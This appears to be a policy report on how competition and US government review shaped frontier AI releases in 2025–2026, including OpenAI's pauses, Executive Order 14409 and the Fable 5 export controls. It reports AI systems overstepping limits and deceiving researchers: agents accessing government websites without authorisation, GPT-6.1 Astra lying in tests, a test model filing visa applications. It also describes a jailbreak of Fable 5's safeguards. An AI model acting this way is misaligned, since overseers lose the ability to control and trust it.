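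In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week with later models. One current tester called the change "reckless" and said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

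Competition is a plausible cause of the shorter tests, but shorter tests aren't always worse. OpenAI was updating its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and a small update may need less testing than a new model. OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published the same month, that it had built automated evaluations to keep up with the faster pace, alongside "deep dives" led by experts. Automated tests can repeat known checks quickly, but they are less likely to find a danger that nobody has thought of. The tester's complaint is therefore serious even if OpenAI ran as many tests as before.

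Safety documents were also late or missing that spring. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public about three weeks before it published the model card, which describes a model's tests and limitations. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. These cases show that the companies were willing to launch without publishing safety documents first, but not that either company skipped the tests.

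### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Some developers account for competition in their own safety rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out what safeguards a dangerous model needs. Its April 2025 update says OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

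In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), but still used it to classify a new model on September 1.

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped that promise in February 2026. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Semafor also reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

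Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about whether Anthropic's old policy had ever promised a pause regardless of what rivals did. Anthropic's own account supports the view that it had. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, says the earlier policy applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The company now argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

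Under its current policy, Anthropic commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate much of AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

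Anthropic makes no firm promise to pause in a close race against careless rivals, although it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases beyond its firm commitments. Armstrong and colleagues predict the least safety in such a race. It is also hard to recognise, because labs rarely have strong evidence of how well competitors guard their unreleased models.

Google DeepMind similarly wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

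In the two-lab game, clauses like these protect a lab from getting 4 while its rival gets 12. They can also discourage the rival from being the first to skip review. If Lab B knows that A will respond to an unreviewed release with one of its own, B can expect something closer to 6 than to 12. But the clauses can just as easily spread a lapse, because after one careless launch every other lab is allowed to loosen its standards. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment helps guard against this by letting rivals and officials see the change and object.

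### OpenAI's delays in August and September 2026

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its own framework required. The company had also recently dealt with a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, that involved OpenAI's systems.

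On August 18, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety.

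OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that securing the company's research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company estimated that its new monitoring used additional computing power equal to roughly 20% of the amount needed to run the monitored models.

The August pause is hard to explain with the simple two-lab game. OpenAI slowed down while its closest rival did not. Axios reported that, four days before the announcement, Anthropic had said its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. A lab that cared only about getting ahead would have kept training.

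However, OpenAI had reasons to stop that had little to do with its rivals. A model that can break out of a research system endangers the company training it. OpenAI had also publicly promised to pause at this point, and breaking that promise just after the Hugging Face attack would have been embarrassing. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reports that by August 10 US lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill. The expected penalty in the game for carrying on had therefore gone up.

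The pause also did not keep Astra off the market for long. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed that the model was the company's first to reach the Critical level. OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra later that month, followed by GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

In September, Amodei called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow frontier development.

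OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models again, after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. It later said the pause lasted from September 20 to October 1.

On September 28 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press, 2026). Gangwar, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, described the launch as cancelled, while the Associated Press called it a delay.

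OpenAI gave up less by holding back this model than it would have by holding back GPT-6 Astra, because it already had three new models on sale. A model that deceives its users and opens apps without permission is also a poor product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep working on it. Restraint was also unusually attractive that week. OpenAI announced its decision the day before AI executives met President Trump in Washington, where several companies signed a voluntary safety accord. Altman had joined the calls for a slowdown, and a reckless launch then would have made him look insincere.

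The calls from rivals may also have made waiting less of a disadvantage. In the basic game, a lab gains by releasing even when its rival waits, so a rival's promise to slow down should make no difference. Such a promise does matter if customers and politicians punish the one company that rushes ahead, or if the labs expect to respond to each other's conduct at later launches. Both conditions were more likely in September 2026 than a year earlier. The September delays therefore give less reason than the August pause to think that OpenAI would wait while its competitors pressed ahead.

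OpenAI also decided when each delay began, which safeguards to add and when to resume. It attributed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra to concerns raised by its own researchers. A company may accept a long delay that it controls and still refuse a shorter one if officials decide when it ends.

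## How voluntary is the US review system?

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, invites but does not require developers to show new models to the government before release. A company that declines still has to guess how officials will react.

### The text of the order

Section 3 of the White House's order, which deals with new models, gave officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to set up the classified hacking benchmark and the threshold for a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. That phrase could mean setting the threshold, judging each model against it, or both.

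The order covers models based only on their hacking ability. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking, although CAISI tests for biological dangers under its separate agreements with developers.

The same officials also had to design, with the industry, the voluntary framework for early government access and the choice of trusted partners.

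Because the threshold is secret, a developer with a strong model can hardly avoid asking the government whether the model is covered. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* advises companies whose models have significant cyber abilities to expect to do so. A company that never asks can truthfully say it didn't know its model was covered, but officials may not accept that excuse.

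The order's 30-day period ends when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes it that way too. News reports often describe the 30 days as time before public release, as The American Bazaar did. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does, so a developer that gave the government 30 days and the partners another 30 would make ordinary customers wait 60 days.

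Early access under section 3 is meant to help officials and the operators of banks, hospitals and power grids repair their own systems first. The section does not direct the government to decide whether a model is safe to release. Another part of the order created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

Formally, a developer can release a model without government approval, but if officials ask for more time, it has no standard to cite.

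Section 3(c) rules out mandatory licensing and preclearance, but its wording covers only what is "in this section". Officials therefore can't cite section 3 as authority to block a launch.

Agencies can still use powers they get from other laws. Section 5 preserves "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency", which includes the export control power that the government used against Anthropic later that month. Presidents routinely put such wording in their orders, and an order can't repeal a statute anyway. Section 3(c) therefore protects developers from only one route to compulsory review. Trump could also remove that protection by amending the order, as quickly as he revoked Biden's.

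### From 90 days to 30

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on May 21. The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the ceremony, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) attributes the cancellation to a call to the president from David Sacks, the former White House AI and crypto czar. One official told reporters that Sacks made the call "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed" the order.

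Frazier and Rozenshtein put the call on Thursday morning, while Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reports that Sacks raised the industry's concerns on Wednesday night. The two accounts broadly agree on his argument. Sacks reportedly told Trump that a federal review could slow American companies and help China, that a voluntary system might become compulsory, and that the companies were already cooperating. He was passing on the concerns of some people in the industry, but neither account identifies the companies behind them.

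Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. Politico reported another explanation, that the top chief executives couldn't come and would have sent deputies, which would have spoiled the photographs. A source quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein said Trump "just hates regulation".

Treasury Secretary Bessent, however, reportedly wanted the order signed. Days before the ceremony, longtime Trump ally Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged the president to go further and make testing of the most advanced models mandatory.

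The abandoned draft also called the framework voluntary, although some coverage made it sound compulsory. The headline of Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal*, for example, compares the proposal to the approval of medicines, as Kevin Hassett had done earlier that month. The leaked version that Gizmodo published does not include Hassett's idea of official approval, and its section 3(c) matches, word for word, that of the order Trump signed twelve days later.

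Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, describes the two texts as "nearly identical". The change that mattered to developers was the cut in government access from up to 90 days to up to 30. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives had objected that the longer period would slow their releases. Some had pushed for 14 days. A smaller edit added the commerce secretary to the officials the framework's designers had to consult. The draft had listed only the head of NIST, who works under him.

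The shorter window also made the review more practical for the government. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months, as Frazier and Rozenshtein recount. At that rate, testers would have had about six models to examine at any one time with a 90-day review, but about two with a 30-day review. CAISI, with its small budget, would have struggled to test six at once.

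Frazier and Rozenshtein thought that even 90 days was justified, given how dangerous the models' hacking abilities could be. They also warned that if the order were cancelled, officials would still get access to models, but through private arrangements made case by case, which the former White House adviser Dean Ball called "opaque and essentially lawless". There was already some evidence for this. Tech Policy Press noted that CAISI was reportedly forming a group from several agencies to run classified tests, though no signed order told it to.

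### The August framework

The 60 days ended on August 1. The following Monday, a White House official told Axios that the framework "was complete by the deadline". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and the official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies. The official would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

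The next day, the White House went over the framework with industry staff. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) adds Microsoft and several smaller companies.

It is less certain which companies accepted the framework. Fortune has reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others agreed to it in August. But Forlini's story, which Fortune ran on the day of the meeting, establishes only that companies attended. Forlini described them as companies that "may choose to participate" and could not tell whether the text was final. Without the text, it would also be hard to tell what a company had agreed to do. It could have promised to submit every covered model, or only to use the agreed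 confidentiality terms if it decided to submit one.

The administration never gave a full reason for keeping the framework private. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and it doesn't require anyone to publish either one. A White House official told Axios that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only participating companies would see the details, and the White House declined to comment.

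The case for keeping the benchmark secret is reasonable. If attackers knew exactly which hacking tasks the government tests, they could learn what officials fear most, and a developer could train its model to score just under the threshold. But neither risk is a reason to keep the public from knowing how long a review lasts, who runs it, or what happens if a developer and the testers disagree. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

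Twenty-eight organisations wrote to Trump on September 9 asking him to release the framework (ARI, 2026). The lobby group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The unusually varied signatories include Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which favour free markets and light regulation, as well as Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress, which usually want more regulation.

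They accepted that the government might have to withhold parts of the text for national security. But they argued that a government with first access to the most powerful models also has "the power to deny or restrict access for the general public", and that people should be able to see how it uses that power. They added that Congress needed the framework to write good laws, and that sharing it only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller labs.

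The framework was still unpublished when they wrote. Whether the White House has released any of it since is unclear.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a separate safety accord at the White House. Microsoft did not sign, although it has a testing agreement with CAISI.

The accord is not law, and nobody can enforce it in court, though it has been given several names. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) uses the president's term for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) uses a comparison that also appears in CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026), where the accord is called "almost like a constitution". "Morally binding" is Trump's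 own phrase.

According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the signatories promised four layers of protection: technical controls on frontier models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

To follow this up, Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its vice chairs are Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson. At its first official meeting, on October 15, the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, says the task force asked the president's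 science advisers for a report on risks to computer systems and critical infrastructure, on biosecurity, and on keeping models under control. According to the White House, the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

The task force has been firmer about accidents. That week, after an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for labs to warn the government early about hacks, breaches and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The tone suggests that reporting is an obligation, but Stan describes no penalty for a lab that fails to report.

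On December 3, the task force and the companies agreed on the first dates for what Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls a "nonbinding accord". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them from a White House statement:

| Date | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Set up an internal team to monitor model safety |
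| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

None of these steps requires a company to show a model to the government, wait before launching it, or cancel a launch after a bad audit. The auditor has no deadline for finishing. A company could meet every deadline in the table and release a new model in mid-January without telling the government.

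The accord could still affect release dates indirectly. If an auditor tells a board committee that safeguards are weak, the committee may tell managers to wait, partly because the directors would look bad if they ignored the warning and something went wrong. Officials who read incident reports may also examine a company's next model more closely. But a company could just as well argue against government review by telling officials that an independent expert has already checked the model, and the accord does not require it to undergo both an audit and government review.

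### Who the testers answer to

Because the review depends on cooperation, developers need to trust the people who handle their models. CAISI has tested more models than any other office, but it has only a small role in the new system. Order 14409 never mentions CAISI, lists its parent institute, NIST, only among the bodies to consult, and gives the key decision to the NSA director. Tech Policy Press called this an evaluation led by the intelligence agencies, with the civilian office pushed aside.

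The White House has also become more involved with the testing centre. On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior officials of the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce Department official said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would be before Trump signed the order.

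That fits the Associated Press story on ABC News, in which two former officials described staff reporting informally to a White House office. But both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and neither includes evidence that anyone in the White House has changed a test result.

But the centre has stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform. Members of Congress began asking why in August. Critics told the Associated Press (AP) that they feared officials might alter or play down results to please the industry. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre and pointed instead to the Super Intelligence Force and to the risk report that Trump had commissioned.

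Under the order, Kratsios and Cairncross also advise the NSA director on covered models. Cairncross and Clayton run the task force's working group on the September accord, and Kratsios attended the December meeting that set the deadlines. A company that gives CAISSI a model with its safeguards removed may therefore, in effect, be showing it to the people who will advise on whether the model is covered and who follow up the company's other promises.

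A developer might like this arrangement because two senior officials who know the test results can settle a disagreement in an afternoon, whereas a technical office without authority can only pass it upwards. But the developer can no longer treat testing as purely technical. A company on bad terms with the White House has more reason to worry about what officials will do with an alarming result, and nobody outside can check whether a rival got the same treatment, because the centre no longer publishes.

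### Voluntary in law, compulsory in practice

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the review is "'voluntary' in name only". It describes the export controls on Anthropic's models as "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models" and calls the result a licensing system. On this view, section 3(c) makes little difference, because a company that has seen the government take a competitor's best product off the market will submit its own model regardless of what the order allows.

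The threat is real, but the Anthropic case is an awkward example of it. Anthropic was already working with government testers when it lost Fable 5, so the government was not punishing a refusal to take part. The Pentagon had earlier designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, but according to Gizmodo, that followed the company's refusal to let the military use its technology for "any lawful purpose" and had nothing to do with testing. Both cases show that the administration will use its other powers against an AI developer, but that threat is a weak reason to submit models for testing if doing so offers no protection.

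The industry's lobbying is better evidence of compulsion. Industry representatives fought to shorten the 90-day review in the May draft, even though the review was voluntary and companies could have refused it. They evidently expected that refusing would be difficult, or that the voluntary period would later become a legal requirement. Sacks reportedly gave Trump the second reason.

The same lobbying also counts against the claim that developers are compelled to submit their models. The government can put pressure on these companies, but in 2026 they also put considerable pressure on the government. They got the rules withdrawn with a phone call on the eve of the signing and cut by two-thirds within a fortnight, which companies under a real licensing system don't usually manage. Three of the largest developers then commented on the draft framework before almost anyone else had seen it.

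Developers' behavior is hard to interpret. In July, Google announced that it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, as Forlini notes. The framework did not exist yet, and Google may have been nervous after what happened to Anthropic. But it had signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May, and a company selling a cybersecurity model has good commercial reasons to let government experts try it. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to testing in 2024, long before anyone had used export controls in this way. Some of the cooperation would clearly happen without any threat.

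The administration says it has never made review compulsory. When Trump signed the order, the White House stressed that the order created no licensing or preclearance system, according to The American Bazaar. The administration's later conduct is consistent with this claim. The September accord has no legal force, Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and the task force began work without proposing any rules.

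This answers the charge that the order is a licensing law in disguise, but not the Center for American Progress's complaint, which is about powers outside the order. The administration could have addressed that complaint by promising not to use export controls or contracts against a company merely because it declined a review, but Section 3(c) contains no such promise.

The pressure also varies a lot between developers. A company whose model has weak hacking abilities can ignore the order at little risk. A company with federal customers, a share price to protect and a model that may cross the secret threshold would take a serious risk by ignoring it. That company's estimate of the risk of a shutdown if it skips review depends almost entirely on the mood of a few officials. Review is still legally voluntary for that company, but calling it voluntary is misleading given the pressure to submit.

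A licensing law could at least give such a company written terms. Frazier and Rozenshtein defended the draft order partly because they thought even a mild written process was better than private deals. The secret framework achieves only some of that, because participating companies know the terms but the public can't tell whether officials follow them.

The clearest evidence that review is voluntary would be a company that declined review for a covered model, released the model anyway and faced no retaliation. Outsiders would have trouble recognising such a case, even if it had already happened, because the threshold is classified and the framework is unpublished.

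## What happened to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June 2026?

On June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed his order, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5 was available to everyone. Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, went only to organisations in Project Glasswing, the programme Anthropic had set up for Mythos Preview. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic expected this in fewer than 5% of sessions.

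Three days later, a government order led Anthropic to switch off both versions. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited access to its new model, GPT-5.6, to about 20 organisations because officials had asked it to.

### What officials knew before June 9

Anthropic notified officials several times of Fable 5's planned launch date and they did not object, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

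The US government also did some testing, but it is unclear how much. Anthropic wrote that in the weeks before the launch it worked with the US government, Britain's AISI, private testers and its own staff to attack Fable 5's safeguards for "thousands of hours in total". The American share of those hours could have been small. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the models, names AISI and several private firms, but no US agency, in its sections on hacking tests. It leaves one outside partner unnamed.

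Within a few hours of getting access, testers at Britain's AISI found a way to make Fable 5 answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to complete several steps of an attack, but not reliably a long one. AISI called these interim results from a "compressed testing window" and was still testing when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic published the findings at launch, so American officials could have read about weaknesses in the safeguards two days before Amazon raised the subject.

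Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for the June order. But the order gave officials until August 1 to design the review, so Anthropic had no finished process to follow on June 9.

Anthropic had therefore given notice and allowed pre-deployment testing, and it treated officials' silence as permission. Neither side reported that officials approved the launch.

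### June 11 and 12

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to its models. In the days after the launch, Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call scheduled on another topic. The officials suggested that he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier models.

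Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, so Jassy's call was probably not the only thing that alarmed the administration.

The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and mentioned a "national security threat" without explaining it.

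Accounts also differ on how Anthropic responded. An official told Fox Business that the company claimed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and couldn't be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred Anthropic from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. Its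 other models stayed available.

Even if the officials' version is right, Anthropic had less than a day between the first request to withdraw Fable 5 and a legal order.

### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic's first description of the bypass, on June 12, made it sound trivial. The company wrote that the technique "essentially" consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities.

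In its account of June 30, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 had also, in one case, produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic said it gave the same task to eight other models and all of them could do it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, attackers could still get this particular help from other models after Fable 5 was removed from the market.

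Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report".

The administration thought the bypass was much more serious. Officials told Fox Business that it unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if people could easily get around the safeguards, Fable 5 might pose risks large enough to justify intervention.

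The argument is sound, but there is little public evidence that the safeguards were that weak. In a public contest, people made about 100,000 attempts to break similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, they found only two methods that worked, each for a single, fairly simple task. AISI got further with Fable 5 itself, so the safeguards did have weaknesses. But AISI didn't report a method that reliably unlocked long attacks, and the Amazon technique, as Anthropic describes it, was much narrower than that.

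Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". According to S&P Global (2026), he said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and identified CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. CAISI would have had only about a day to assess the Amazon report, unless it was already worried about the model. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers later praised even the original safeguards.

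### The quarrel over Project Glasswing

Officials had another reason to distrust Anthropic. Before the launch, the company gave the government a list of 111 organisations it wanted to add to Project Glasswing, and the administration approved them. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China, according to *Washington Post* reporting that Herrera and Nolan recount. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. SK Telecom, which other reports named as the company, said there was no basis for linking it with China.

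The *Post* also reported the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* suggests the directive may have been "locked and loaded" by then.

A dispute about which foreign organisations could use Mythos would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5. A way around Fable 5's safeguards is a much weaker reason to restrict Mythos 5, because Anthropic had lifted that version's hacking safeguards for vetted organisations. Officials may also have included Mythos 5 simply because it was the same underlying model as Fable 5, but the bypass was probably not their only concern.

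The administration had also been fighting with Anthropic since the winter over military use of Claude, and David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, had called the company "woke". Kahn (2026) reported that night, in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, that some observers therefore saw the order as punishment. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, couldn't tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery". Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were.

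If the quarrel over Glasswing or the older feud drove the decision, more testing of Fable 5 would not have prevented it.

### The legal power behind the order

The Commerce Department used export control law, which normally governs what American companies send abroad. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the department's action the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

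An "is informed" letter is quick because one department can issue it alone. When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. Kessler told Congress that these letters don't need the same sign-off and that the Anthropic letter had no interagency review.

Lutnick cited two legal provisions, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. One is a regulation covering exports that could help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other, part of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

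The regulation is a poor fit for the order. It applies to a short list of countries, but the order applied to everyone who was not a US citizen or lawful resident, including people in allied countries. The letter also didn't explain how Fable 5 or Mythos 5 would help a foreign intelligence service.

The harder legal question is whether letting foreigners use a model counts as exporting it. Under the "deemed exports" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But a Fable 5 user types a question and gets an answer, without ever seeing the model's source code or its weights, the trained numbers that make it work.

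Earlier rules favour Anthropic on this point. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside these regulations, and in 2016 it said that potential access to a technology does not count as a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

The government's best reply is that a rival could distill the model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. With enough answers, the rival could copy much of what makes the model valuable. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese labs do this, and it built classifiers into Fable 5 to stop them. But the comparison with object code also weakens this reply, because the rules do not treat object code as source code just because someone might, with great effort, reconstruct the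 source code from it.

The order was easier to justify for Anthropic's own foreign employees, at least those who worked directly with the weights, because giving someone the weights probably does release the technology.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick 12 questions about the letter. They asked in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether Commerce had followed the notice and consultation steps the law requires for controls on emerging technology, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic had to do to get the restrictions lifted.

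On June 23 a company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in federal court in Washington. Anthropic chose to comply and negotiate. It was losing sales every day, so winning a lawsuit months later would have helped it little.

### How Anthropic got its models back

Over the weekend after the order, Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable 5 would return to general release "as soon as possible", according to InfoQ (2026). Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but the talks stalled two days later. Officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer can build.

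They eventually settled for the new classifier described earlier, which still occasionally misses the Amazon technique. Some of the burden fell on the people the policy was meant to help. CyberScoop pointed out that the restrictions would probably make Fable 5 even harder to use for defending computer systems.

On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he kept the ban on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fortune (2026) reported that about 200 companies had been using Mythos models through Glasswing earlier that month.

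Fable 5 took longer to return because several agencies had to agree to lift the ban, though a single department had imposed it in an afternoon. On June 27 the Pentagon and the National Security Agency had still not approved the model's return, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). A developer planning for a shutdown should expect it to last longer than the technical repair.

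Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes him as writing that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". An export control had become an approval process for a product on sale to the American public, although the June order had ruled out using its terms to create such a process.

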